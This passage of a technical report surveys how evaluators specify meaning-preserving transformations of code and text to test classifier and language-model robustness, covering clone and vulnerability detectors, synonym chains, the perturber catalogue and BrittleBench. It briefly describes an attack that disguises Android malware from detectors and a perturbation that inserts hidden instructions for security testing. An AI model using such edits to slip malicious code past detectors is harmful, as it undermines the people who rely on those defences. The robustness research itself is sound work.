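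Their attack on Android malware detectors succeeded without that freedom. It copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and put them behind opaque predicates so that they never ran. A classifier that only inspected the file still counted the copied code. To keep the altered apps plausible, the researchers let each piece add at most one new permission and checked that the apps installed and started. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and attacked a standard classifier and a version hardened against such attacks. Before the attack, the standard classifier caught 5,330 of the malicious test apps and the hardened one caught 4,108. The attack disguised every one of these apps that the researchers' software could process without crashing, and took a few minutes per app on average.

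### Sequences of up to *k* edits

Another way to define the set is to limit the number of edits. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, fix a list of transformations and let an attacker apply up to $k$ of them in a row. They call this attacker a $k$-adversary. It looks for the sequence that maximizes the model's loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the model's output is:

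$$\max_{q \in Q^{\le k}} L(q(x), y(x)),$$

where $Q^{\le k}$ is the set of all sequences of at most $k$ transformations from the list.

The number of sequences grows quickly with $k$. Their list of seven transformations gives 7 sequences of length one, 49 of length two and 343 of length three, and 19,607 in total up to length five. A list of 51 transformations gives about 135,000 sequences up to length three and 352 million up to length five.

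These counts include duplicates because different sequences can produce the same program. Five of the seven transformations edit different parts of a function, so their order makes no difference. An attacker who uses each of the five at most once can choose from 326 ordered sequences, but these produce at most 32 different combinations of edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore ignore the order of these five.

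The counts can also be much too low, since a single transformation may have many possible results. For example, the function `put` has four parameters. If an attacker can choose names for them from a list of 1,000, renaming all four gives about 994 billion variants in one step. So $k$ doesn't measure how large the set is, or how different a variant looks from the original.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the space of possible changes is infinite and that "we cannot hope to model every possible adversary". Some of the seven changes they do model are also questionable. They call a change semantics-preserving if the program returns the same output for every input. One change inserts print statements, which alter what the program prints but not what it returns. Another shuffles a function's parameters, which breaks the code that calls the function unless that code changes too. Neither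 change would be valid for a vulnerability detector if the definition also counted printed output and held the rest of the program fixed.

They tested models that guess a function's name from its body, which is not a classification task. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that it finds). One model's F1 on Java code fell from 40.8 to 17.9 when the attacker could make one edit, and to 14.6 when the attacker could also apply the five order-independent edits together. A model trained to withstand single edits started at 37.9 and scored 34.6 and 33.8 under the same attacks. Training on single edits therefore also helped against a sequence, though the sequence was made up of the same edits used in training.

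The choice of transformations can matter more than the number of ways to carry them out. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) tested clone detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether two programs do the same job. They counted only eight distinct types of transformation in the earlier work they reviewed. They had a language model invent 20 more for Python and write the code to apply them.

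Their search applies every available transformation to the original program, discards any result that is invalid or fails the program's tests, and keeps the five that the detector scores as least similar to the original. It then repeats the process on those five, for ten rounds in total. With 20 transformations, the search examines at most 920 programs, although there are about ten trillion sequences of length ten. It may therefore miss variants that the detector would score as much less similar to the original than any it finds.

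The detectors rate each pair from 0 (clone) to 1 (not a clone), so a perfect detector would give every variant a 0. For a detector based on CodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on code, the search found variants with these average ratings:

| Transformations available to the search | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Four common types, existing implementation | 0.24 |
| The same four types, new implementation | 0.51 |
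| The same four types, five implementations of each | 0.53 |
| Twenty new types | 0.95 |

Five ways of carrying out each of the four common types were hardly better than one good way. The new types raised the rating almost to the maximum. A specification that only named the four types would have been the same before and after the improvement from 0.24 to 0.51.

Hooda and colleagues checked validity and equivalence but not plausibility. A transformation called "Cyclic Variable Rotation with Lambda Chaining" probably produces code that a reviewer would question. It is also of limited use because it worked on only 11 of 1,000 programs, while the most widely applicable new transformation worked on 840. Zhu and colleagues partly avoid the plausibility problem by deriving their 48 transformations from changes that programmers made in real projects.

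### Conditions for a safe edit

Most transformations are safe only in some places, so a catalogue has to give the conditions under which each one applies. Converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop is a good example. This loop counts the characters in a string that aren't spaces:

```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++) {
    if (s[i] == ' ') continue;
    letters++;
}
```

The obvious conversion moves `i = 0` in front of the loop and `i++` to the end of its body:

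```c
size_t i = 0;
while (i < len) {
    if (s[i] == ' ') continue;
    letters++;
    i++;
}
```

These loops do different things. In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the update `i++`, but in a `while` loop it jumps back to the condition and skips the update. When the second version reaches a space, `i` stops increasing and the loop never ends. An attacker who controls the string can hang the program by including a space, so the conversion has added a vulnerability.

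An applicability condition can prevent this by excluding any loop with a `continue` of its own. A `continue` that belongs to a nested loop is harmless. Alternatively, the transformation can put a copy of `i++` before each of the loop's own `continue` statements, which makes it more complicated but lets it apply to more loops.

The variable `i` also needs a condition, because in the original it exists only inside the loop. After the conversion, it can clash with another `i` in the surrounding code unless the tool encloses the new declaration and the loop in braces. A `do-while` loop always runs its body at least once, so a tool that converts to one must add a check before the loop in case the original would have run the body zero times.

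Xu and colleagues gave several more examples in an earlier version of their study, which had eight transformations:

- Swapping the two sides of an operation is safe for addition of numbers but not for joining strings. It is also unsafe if either side calls a function, since the calls would then happen in a different order.
- Two statements can trade places if neither depends on the other and neither has side effects.
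- A redundant statement must not come directly after a `return` or `break`, where it could never run.

It is easy to include an unsound rule by mistake. The same version also replaced words inside string constants with synonyms, such as "failure" for "error", which changes the program's output if it prints that string.

Strict conditions make a transformation safer but reduce the number of places where it applies. Of the 16 transformations in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), only four applied to every one of the 2,732 functions in a vulnerability test set, and those four changed only whitespace, comments and dead code. Even with a varied list of transformations, most functions may receive only trivial edits, so evaluators should report how often each transformation applied.

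### Why order matters

The order in which a tool applies transformations can change which variants it produces. Suppose one transformation replaces a constant with a sum, so that `5` becomes `2 + 3`, and another swaps the two sides of an addition. Applying them in that order to `x = 5` produces `x = 3 + 2`. In the opposite order, there is no addition to swap at first, so the result is `x = 2 + 3`.

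The order of transformations can also affect their safety. Inserting the line `int tmp = 0;` is fine in a function that has no variable called `tmp`, but if an earlier step has renamed `count` to `tmp`, the insertion can stop the program from compiling. A tool must therefore check each step's conditions on the program produced by the previous step, not only on the original. If each step preserves the semantics of the program it is applied to, so does the whole sequence. However, steps that are plausible individually can together produce implausible code, because one redundant statement looks like something left over from debugging while a hundred look like an attack.

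Some transformations undo each other. Converting every `for` loop to a `while` loop and then back counts as two steps but achieves little. Xu and colleagues apply their transformations in seven phases, always in the same order. This makes the procedure repeatable, but other orders could lead to variants that it never produces.

### A catalogue of 51 operators

Xu and colleagues' framework, Systematic Code Transformation, contains 51 transformations, or operators, and classifies each by the level of code it works on, its target and the kind of edit it makes. There are three levels, starting with single words, and seven targets, including identifiers, constants, ordinary statements and loops. The edit can be a replacement, a redundancy (adding something that has no effect) or a reordering. Each operator checks the variable bindings, types, dependencies and control flow that it might disturb,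 and the framework then parses the new code to make sure it is still valid. For complete programs, the researchers also ran the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs and found no differences in exit status, printed output or written files.

The classification makes gaps easier to see, but only among the changes the researchers chose to cover. Programmers routinely make all four kinds of change that the catalogue excludes. They might, for example, change the interface of `put` so that it returns an error code, move its bounds check into a helper function, replace a call to `memcpy` with `memmove`, or replace a linear search with a binary search.

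Some of these exclusions make sense for a detector that sees one function at a time. If the faulty check in `put` moves to a helper function, nobody can tell from `put` alone whether it is vulnerable. That reason does not justify leaving out changes to library calls and algorithms. A detector could withstand all 51 operators and still fail when someone writes the same function in a different way.

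### How 14 clone detectors performed

Xu and colleagues tested 14 clone detectors on three benchmarks. BigCloneBench contains Java methods from open-source projects, and the other two, GCJ and OJClone, contain Java and C programs. Ten of the detectors are neural networks or other models trained to detect clones, and the other four are prompted language models. The researchers compared performance on the original code with performance on code transformed using a light set of 11 operators and using all 51.

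In 25 cases, a trained detector started with an F1 above 90% on one of the benchmarks. In 21 of these, its F1 fell by at least 10 points under the full set of 51 operators. The table gives F1 before and after the full set for some of the detectors, with the language models in the last four rows.

| Detector | GCJ, original | GCJ, rewritten | OJClone, original | OJClone, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
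| CodeBERT | 94.06% | 19.89% | 99.70% | 52.93% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.83% | 11.76% | 99.32% | 64.90% |
| xASTNN | 92.93% | 15.68% | 99.25% | 90.35% |
| FA-AST | 99.04% | 43.50% | 94.56% | 77.50% |
| Llama | 83.72% | 68.34% | 85.92% | 82.95% |
| GPT-OSS | 99.24% | 73.20% | 93.93% | 91.94% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 98.48% | 57.55% | 96.50% | 82.55% |
| Jev | 99.75% | 91.44% | 93.62% | 92.47% |

Scores on the original programs did not predict robustness well. On OJClone, CodeBERT and xASTNN scored within half a point of each other on the original programs, but xASTNN scored 37 points higher on the rewritten ones. The ranking reversed on GCJ, where CodeBERT did better than xASTNN on the rewritten programs.

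The language models lost fewer points on GCJ, where the worst of them lost 41 and every trained detector lost at least 52. The two groups had separate evaluation sets, so this comparison is approximate. The language models were also much weaker on BigCloneBench, where Llama started at 55% and the others at between 30% and 41%, so a small loss there doesn't indicate much robustness.

The light set of 11 operators could make a detector look much more robust than the full set of 51 did. Averaged over repeated runs on GCJ, GPT-OSS lost 2.2 points under the light set and 27.2 under the full set, so an evaluator who used only the light set would have called it robust. Other detectors failed with fewer operators. Toma, for example, lost most of its performance on BigCloneBench under the light set alone.

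Even the full set covers only a small sample of the rewrites the operators can produce. The table's scores on rewritten programs come from one randomly generated set of rewrites, and the researchers generated at most three sets for any test. They did not search for the variant of each program that the classifier handles worst, so worst-case performance could be considerably lower.

### What the F1 scores leave out

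A clone detector can keep a fairly high F1 score even when it can barely tell clones from non-clones. On rewritten BigCloneBench code, the F1 of ASTNN, a relative of xASTNN, fell from 95.9% to 88.6%. It still recognized almost every clone, but it also labeled 98.6% of the non-clone pairs as clones. About four in five pairs in that benchmark are clones, so a detector that labeled every pair a clone would have scored about the same.

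A lower F1 can also have different causes. Sometimes the detector still scores clones above other pairs, but its cut-off is in the wrong place. On BigCloneBench, the best possible cut-off would have raised Jev's F1 on rewritten code from 38% to 78%. In other cases, the detector can no longer tell the pairs apart. On GCJ, the trained detectors scored a random clone pair above a random non-clone pair at least 95% of the time before the code was rewritten. Afterwards, seven of the eight detectors with available scores did so 37% to 57% of the time, which is close to guessing.

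Part of the damage came from the length of the rewritten code. CodeBERT processes only a limited amount of each program, and across 46 test conditions on GCJ, rewriting pushed 52% of its inputs over that limit. In a matched comparison, CodeBERT's answer changed on 15.8% of the clone pairs that went over the limit and 8.8% of those that stayed within it, so length doesn't explain all of the errors.

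### Which edits do the most damage

Reordering changed the F1 of the trained detectors by less than one point in 27 of 29 tests, even though it altered 90% of the GCJ programs. On GCJ, CodeBERT lost 0.1 points under reordering, 29 under replacement and 74 under redundancy. The effect on vulnerability detectors also depends on the type of edit. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, expanding conditional branches lowered performance by an average of 1.3%, while negating their conditions lowered it by 15.8%. A declared set can therefore contain a huge number of variants and still be an easy test if its edit types barely affect the classifier.

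A simple edit is sometimes enough to mislead a classifier. Xu and colleagues renamed 15 identifiers in one program, for example changing `numCases` to `lie`. CodeBERT had correctly matched this program with 21 others before the renaming, and matched it with none afterward. In another program, they replaced expressions such as `i` with `i * 1` in five places. CodeBERT had correctly rejected 277 of 283 non-clone pairs containing that program before the change, and rejected 205 afterward. Neither edit looks much like something a programmer would write, so a strict plausibility test might exclude both.

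Repeating an edit usually lowered performance further, but how much further depended on the edit. On GCJ, the researchers inserted redundant computations at every suitable place, for up to four rounds. The median loss was about 25 points after one round and 70 after four. Four rounds of inserting redundant branches made the programs just as long, but the loss was only 48 points. The number of edits, like the $k$ of a $k$-adversary, is therefore a poor measure of how hard a test is. By the fourth round, the programs were more than four times their original length, which a human reviewer would surely notice.

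The exact form of an edit can matter too. Xu and colleagues compared different ways of making the same kind of change, making the same number of edits at the same places in each program. On GCJ, turning `while` loops into `for` loops lowered ASTNN's score by 6.1 points, while turning them into `do-while` loops lowered it by 8.6. Turning `for` loops into either `while` or `do-while` loops lowered CodeBERT's score by about one point, but the two conversions often caused different mistakes. Of the pairs that CodeBERT newly misclassified under at least one conversion, it misclassified only 38% under both.

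This wasn't true of every detector or every edit. The two conversions of `for` loops each lowered ASTNN's score by 69.8 points and caused exactly the same errors. But an evaluator can't know in advance which alternatives will behave alike. A catalogue entry such as "convert loops" is too vague to define a set, because it doesn't specify which kind of loop is converted, which kind it becomes, or how the tool handles a `continue`.

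## Specifying transformations of text

An evaluator can't write an exact applicability condition for a rule such as "replace a word with a synonym", because a film review has no outputs to compare and no standard defines what an English sentence means. Most specifications for text therefore keep each change small and limit how many changes a variant may contain.

### Degrees of sameness

Researchers who study paraphrase disagree about how to define it. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) lists definitions that require the same meaning, roughly the same meaning, or only that two sentences appear in similar contexts. Each definition would give a sentiment classifier a different transformation space.

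*Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), a review of the field, gives several definitions of paraphrase, including the strict test that each text follows from the other. *Reluctant Paraphrase* requires only that one sentence be true in every possible situation where the other is true. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" meet this looser definition but not the strict one. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, notes that a listener who knows which dog the speaker owns would still treat them as equivalent.

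The looser definition fails badly if an evaluator applies it twice. "The film is wonderful" and "the film is dreadful" both imply "the film is wonderful or dreadful", so the definition counts each of them as a paraphrase of that third sentence. Two steps can therefore turn a positive review into a negative one, and any two sentences can be connected in the same way.

Whether a substitution preserves meaning also depends on context. Wahle points out that "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money, but not in one about a boat tied up on the bank. "We met at the club" means the same as "we met at the nightclub" only if the speaker didn't mean a sports club.

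Many evaluators give each pair of texts a similarity score and accept the pair if the score reaches a threshold. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) treats paraphrase recognition this way, but found that shared words and sentence structure strongly affected most scoring methods, including some designed to measure meaning. This is a problem because texts with similar wording can differ in meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice but changes no other word, while "avoid procrastination" gives the same advice as the original and shares no words with it.

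### How "good" becomes "bad"

Graded sameness causes trouble when changes accumulate. Kamps, Marx and colleagues, in *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, studied WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words into sets of synonyms. They linked any two words that share a set and found this chain:

good → sound → heavy → big → bad

Each synonym substitution that leads from "good" to "bad" is reasonable in some context. A good argument is a sound argument, a sound sleeper is a heavy sleeper, a heavy loss is a big loss, and a big mistake is a bad mistake. Kamps and colleagues attribute this partly to words having many senses, since WordNet lists 25 for "good" and 14 for "bad". About a quarter of WordNet's adjectives belong to the same linked group as these two.

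They also labeled an adjective positive if it was fewer synonym steps from "good" than from "bad". The labels agreed with hand-made word lists for 68% of 349 adjectives, so the number of steps is only weak evidence of sentiment.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, ran into the same problem even though they built their synonym list to avoid it. They started from an embedding designed to place antonyms far apart, and allowed each word to change into up to eight of its nearest neighbours. When they followed chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, they found that 19,122 words were connected in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Most of the other words had no neighbours. A classifier that gave the same output under every chain of these substitutions would therefore treat "excellent"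 and "terrible" as interchangeable.

An earlier attack chose each substitute based on the already altered text. The same word could therefore change several times, and changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others, which made the set of variants hard to define. Jia and colleagues instead define every substitution relative to the original sentence and let each word change only once, so "good" can become "sound" but cannot then change again.

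Meaning can still drift across a whole review if many of its words change. In one example, "the creature looked very cheesy" became "the creature seemed supremely dorky" in a review with 15 altered words. Limiting the number of edits restricts this drift. *SAFER* (2020), a method for proving robustness to synonym changes, lets an attacker replace at most $R$ words of a sentence. As with code, though, the number of edits is a poor measure of their effect. A limit of three edits would exclude a change of fifteen harmless synonyms but allow the deletion of a "not".

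### A language for string transformations

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, designed a small language for writing down such sets exactly. A specification is a set of pairs,

$$S = \{(T_1, d_1), \dots, (T_m, d_m)\},$$

where $T_i$ is a transformation and $d_i$ is the maximum number of times a variant may use it. Each transformation has two parts. A pattern picks out the pieces of text that the transformation may change, and a replacement function takes a matching piece and returns the set of strings that may replace it.

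For example, a transformation that deletes common function words has a pattern that matches words such as "are" and "at", and its replacement function returns the empty string. If $d = 1$, the variants of "They are at school" are "They at school", "They are school" and the original sentence. Raising $d$ to 2 adds "They school".

A specification can combine several transformations. Suppose that one replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", that another swaps two adjacent vowels, and that a variant may use each of them once. The sentence "This house is nice" then has six variants:

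- This house is nice
- This house is enjoyable
- This house is pleasant
- This huose is nice
- This huose is enjoyable
- This huose is pleasant

A string $z$ belongs to $S(x)$ exactly when two steps can turn $x$ into $z$. The first step chooses non-overlapping pieces of $x$ that match the patterns, with at most $d_i$ pieces for each $T_i$. The second step replaces every chosen piece with one of the strings that its replacement function returns.

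Since every match has to be in the original text, no transformation can alter what another has inserted. After "nice" is replaced with "pleasant", the vowel rule can't turn it into "plaesant", and a synonym rule that replaces "good" can't then replace the new word with one of its own synonyms. The order of the edits also makes no difference, whereas a tool that rewrites code has to recheck its conditions after every step. The restriction leaves out some realistic edits, because a person who writes "pleasant" instead of "nice" may well mistype it.

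The language has little support for handling context. A replacement function receives only the matching text, so the rule for "nice" would also turn "a nice distinction", meaning a subtle one, into "a pleasant distinction". An evaluator can write patterns that match longer phrases, such as "a nice house", but then has to think of every such phrase.

The quality of a specification therefore depends on its word lists. Zhang and colleagues took synonyms from PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, and allowed each word only its closest synonyms with the same part of speech. Even this cautious rule turned "a dream cast of solid female talent" into "a dreaming casting of solid female talent", and the prediction of a normally trained sentiment classifier changed from positive to negative. Hardly anyone would write the new phrase, but most readers would probably still take it as praise.

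### How many variants a specification allows

The number of variants has a simple formula when a specification only replaces words. Suppose that a text has $n$ replaceable words, that each has $k$ synonyms, and that a variant may change at most $d$ of them. To change exactly $j$ words, we choose which $j$ they are and then pick one of $k$ synonyms for each. The total is

$$|S(x)| = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j} k^j.$$

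If a text has ten replaceable words with four synonyms each, and at most three words may change, there are 1 + 40 + 720 + 7,680 = 8,441 possible strings. If all ten may change, each word has five options, including itself, so there are $5^{10}$ strings.

| Maximum changes $d$ | Strings for $n = 10$, $k = 4$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 761 |
| 3 | 8,441 |
| 5 | 320,249 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

Limiting changes to three words keeps fewer than one in a thousand of the strings in the unlimited set. Most of the excluded strings change seven or more of the ten words, and each change could alter the meaning.

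If no two transformations can match the same piece of text, the size of the combined space is the product of their individual sizes. In the house example, three options for "nice" and two for "house" make six strings. The product is too high when two transformations can match the same text, since only one of them may change it, and when different edits produce the same string, as when deleting either "o" from "good" gives "god".

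Real texts produce much larger sets. With no limit on the number of changed words, the median film review in the experiments of Jia and colleagues had $10^{31}$ variants, and the largest count was $10^{271}$. Typos produce more variants than synonyms because a text has more characters than words. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 68,002 variants of a 56-word text with up to four function words deleted and two words replaced by synonyms. A 300-character text with up to four characters deleted and one replaced by a character from a neighbouring key had more than 20 billion.

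If the set of variants is small enough, an evaluator can test them all and get the exact worst-case accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did this for a sentiment classifier that reads text one character at a time, allowing one swap of adjacent characters and one neighbouring-key typo per sentence. The classifier was right on 77.0% of the original sentences, but it got every variant right for only 23.0% of them. HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose promising edits, lowered accuracy only to 36.5%, so it missed failures on 13.5% of the sentences.

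Zhang and colleagues allowed only one use of each transformation because larger sets would have taken too long to enumerate. For news articles they allowed two uses, but only within the first 30 or 35 characters. These limits are little evidence of how many typos a reader can tolerate. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes later work that proves robustness over sets built from the same transformations.

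### The perturber catalogue

Even with a specification language, each evaluator still has to write the rules, and two evaluators can use the same name for different rules. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) gives this as the reason for publishing a standard catalogue, since "typos" can mean different edits in different studies. The differences can be large. Zhang and colleagues allowed one or two typos of each type in a text, whereas *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test for language models, gave every word a 50% chance of a typo.

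Perturber is a program that offers 68 named transformations, which Tran calls perturbations, in 11 families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Control | return the text unchanged |
| Word-level | write "colour" for "color", or "there" for "their" |
| Character | replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter |
| Formatting | double some of the spaces |
| Schema | reorder the fields in a description of a data format |
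| Normalization | write "for example" for "e.g." |
| Padding | add quotation marks before and after the text |
| Context | put an emotional phrase in front of the text |
| Paraphrasing | have a language model reword the text |
| Reasoning | have a language model restate the text using a double negative |
| Adversarial | add instructions that a human reader cannot see |

The catalogue alone has three entries for typos. One makes character-level errors, one imitates keyboard mistakes, and one prompts a language model to write the text with natural typos.

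Each call to the program applies exactly one transformation. For the rule-based ones, the caller also supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so the same call always gives the same result. To combine transformations, the caller feeds the output of one call into the next. The order matters, unlike in the language of Zhang and colleagues. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging them first gives "Helloworld".

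Every entry also has a scope flag. An edit is in scope if a real user could plausibly make it and it doesn't change the text's meaning. Tran marks eight transformations as out of scope, including those that insert hidden instructions, but keeps them available for security tests.

The flag doesn't depend on the task, so an evaluator still has to decide which edits preserve the label. Putting an emotional phrase in front of a quiz question doesn't change the answer, but a sentiment classifier may be right to treat the same phrase as evidence. Some entries include conditions that happen to suit sentiment classification. For example, the rule that deletes common words keeps negations, so it won't turn "not good" into "good".

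To test whether the edits preserve meaning, Tran asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing. The average same-meaning rate was 0.67 for the in-scope transformations and 0.15 for the out-of-scope ones, which served as a control because they change the content. The rate was 1.00 for formatting, normalization and padding, and 0.74 for word-level edits.

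Tran explains each family's low scores separately. Character edits deliberately change how a text looks, though a person can still recover its meaning. Putting an emotional phrase or a persona in front of a text can reasonably make it look like a different message. The schema edits scored low because only one or two of the test inputs were in the right format, and the judge misclassified structural changes as changes of meaning.

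These explanations are plausible, but they weaken the test. If the character edits preserve meaning, the judge was wrong about many of them, and its other verdicts are less trustworthy. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly be the same question. None of the explanations accounts for the score on word-level edits, which the judge marked as changing the meaning about a quarter of the time. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since the edits include swapping "to" for "too" and replacing words with synonyms. Tran built all the pairs from six hand-picked inputs and presents the results as a check that the method works, not as reliable scores for each transformation.

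### Paraphrases that no pattern can produce

None of the rule-based transformations turns "I did not enjoy it" into "it left me cold and I want my money back". In Zhang and colleagues' specification language, an evaluator could write a pattern that matches the whole first sentence and a replacement function that returns the second. But to cover other paraphrases, the function would need a list of every way to express the opinion, and the evaluator would still face the original problem of making that list.

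In 2013, the linguists Bhagat and Hovy described 25 classes of what they call quasi-paraphrase, each relaxing strict equivalence in a different way. They hoped that researchers could concentrate on a few classes "without concern for missing important material". They drew the classes from earlier theories and from paraphrases in two collections of text, so the list may lack types absent from these sources.

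*Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) distinguishes textual paraphrases from atomic paraphrases, which maps well onto the distinction between variants and transformations. A textual paraphrase is a pair of texts of any length that have the same meaning for whatever reason. An atomic paraphrase depends on a single linguistic change to something like a word or phrase, and must meet the conditions in the typology. An atomic type therefore resembles a transformation with an applicability condition, while a textual paraphrase may combine many such transformations.

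The types vary in how precisely they describe a change. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts ten types into four groups. One group covers changes to single words, such as inflection, spelling and substitutes with the same polarity, and another covers sentence structure, such as nested clauses and punctuation. A programmer could write rules for much of this. A third group covers changes that spread the meaning over different words. The last covers "any other changes", such as new word order, which makes the typology nominally complete but doesn't specify what those changes are. The sentence about wanting one's money back belongs in these last two groups, but knowing that doesn't help a program generate it.

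Typologies are more useful as checklists. Zhang and colleagues' word-level transformations delete function words, repeat words and substitute synonyms, and checking them against the types shows that none moves a clause or makes an active sentence passive. There is also some evidence that the types capture something real. Wahle reports that language models trained on them identified plagiarized Wikipedia passages with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for people.

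Many evaluators now ask a language model to write the paraphrases. Perturber has nine such transformations, including changing only the vocabulary, changing only the grammar, simplifying the text, rewriting it in a formal or casual register, and translating it into another language and back. Tran notes that meaning drifts more when the other language is more distant from the original, so the choice of language controls the strength of the paraphrase.

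Such rewrites produce variants that patterns can't, but they make the declared set hard to specify, because it contains whatever a particular model might write in response to a particular prompt. Nobody can enumerate that set, and Tran excludes these transformations from the guarantee that the same call gives the same output. An evaluator can make a test repeatable by saving the paraphrases, but the result then covers only the saved texts.

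### BrittleBench

Romanou and colleagues tested both patterns and model-written paraphrases. They studied general-purpose language models rather than trained classifiers, but most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice and so had a fixed list of possible answers. The researchers applied four groups of transformations to eight existing benchmarks: word-level edits such as typos and split words; padding with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines; added context such as a persona; and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. They ran six open-weight models and two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

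They call a change semantics-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to answer it, which this report calls label-preserving. A language-model judge found five failures in 2,400 cases of the four word-level edits most likely to cause damage, so 99.8% met the standard. The failures involved edits such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a description of a quantity. Comparing this result with perturber's 0.74 for word-level edits doesn't show that one set of edits is much safer, because the judges and texts were different. The judges were also asked different questions, which matters because a garbled question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer.

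The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points. For each benchmark, Romanou and colleagues used whichever transformation in the group lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
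| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The worst-case accuracy over the same variants would be lower than these drops imply. Each figure comes from applying one transformation to every question in a benchmark, whereas an attacker could choose the most damaging one for each question. Combining transformations also did more harm than applying one alone. On one benchmark, some pairs cut the accuracy of Qwen 8B by up to about 45%, and the order affected the result.

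A single transformation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A swap between two closely ranked models counts as a change, so this figure may make the effect seem larger than it is. But some transformations changed the ranking considerably. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave rankings that correlated with the originals at only 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. For split words and extra spaces around punctuation, the correlation was about 0.9.

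Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be the transformation. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The term with $\mathrm{Var}_D$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the term with $\mathrm{Var}_P$ measures how often the answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the wording changes. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while another model answers every question correctly in exactly half of its wordings. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but all of the first model's variance comes from the questions and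 all of the second model's comes from the wording.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version of a question only once and some answers may have changed by chance. The shares also depend on the declared set. Adding more padding variants would raise the share for a model that is sensitive to padding, even though the model had not changed.

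Paraphrases lowered accuracy the least for every model in the table except GPT-5, and occasionally raised it. Romanou and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models may be more robust to free rewording than to typos and stray characters, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing varied human phrasing with the standard language that models handle best. If the second explanation is right, a classifier that passes a test on model-written paraphrases could still misclassify a human-written review such as "it left me cold and I want my money back".

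## Checking that a transformation preserves meaning

A transformation that swaps the two sides of a comparison should turn the check `i > n` in `put` into `n < i`. A bug in the tool could make it produce `n <= i`, which is equivalent to `i >= n`, the security patch. If the evaluator trusts the tool, the variant keeps the label "vulnerable". A detector that correctly outputs "safe" is then scored as wrong, while one that doesn't distinguish `<` from `<=` is scored as correct.

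A detector trained on such variants learns wrong labels. In this case, it learns that the repaired function is vulnerable. A transformation can also add a vulnerability to a safe function, as the faulty conversion of a `for` loop containing `continue` does, and the result enters the training data labeled "safe".

Even a low rate of labeling errors can greatly reduce a worst-case score. Suppose 1% of variants have a different correct label from the original, and an evaluator tests 100 variants of each function. About 63% of functions will have at least one mislabeled variant, so a detector that classified every variant correctly would score only about 37%.

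An attack adds to the problem because it searches for variants that change the detector's answer, and a good detector changes its answer precisely when the correct label changes. Evaluators should therefore check the variants that an attack found, as Bartoldson and colleagues did with their images. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked behaviour by running variants their attack had generated, but only for Juliet, a set of executable vulnerability-detection programs.

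### How 39 published transformations fared

Published transformations can fail to preserve meaning surprisingly often. The evidence comes from *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, in which Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen planned to improve vulnerability detectors by running a detector on several rewrites of a function and combining its predictions by vote. They found 28 publications that used 94 different transformations in total. Variable renaming was the most common, appearing in 25 of the publications.

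Nineteen of the publications shared their code. Four of those offered several transformations that worked on C, 39 in total. Hort and colleagues applied each one to functions from Devign, a dataset of C functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 of the results. They rejected 23 of the 39 transformations because they found at least one result that behaved differently from the original function.

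One faulty transformation moved the declaration of a loop variable into the loop. Here is an example of how that goes wrong:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

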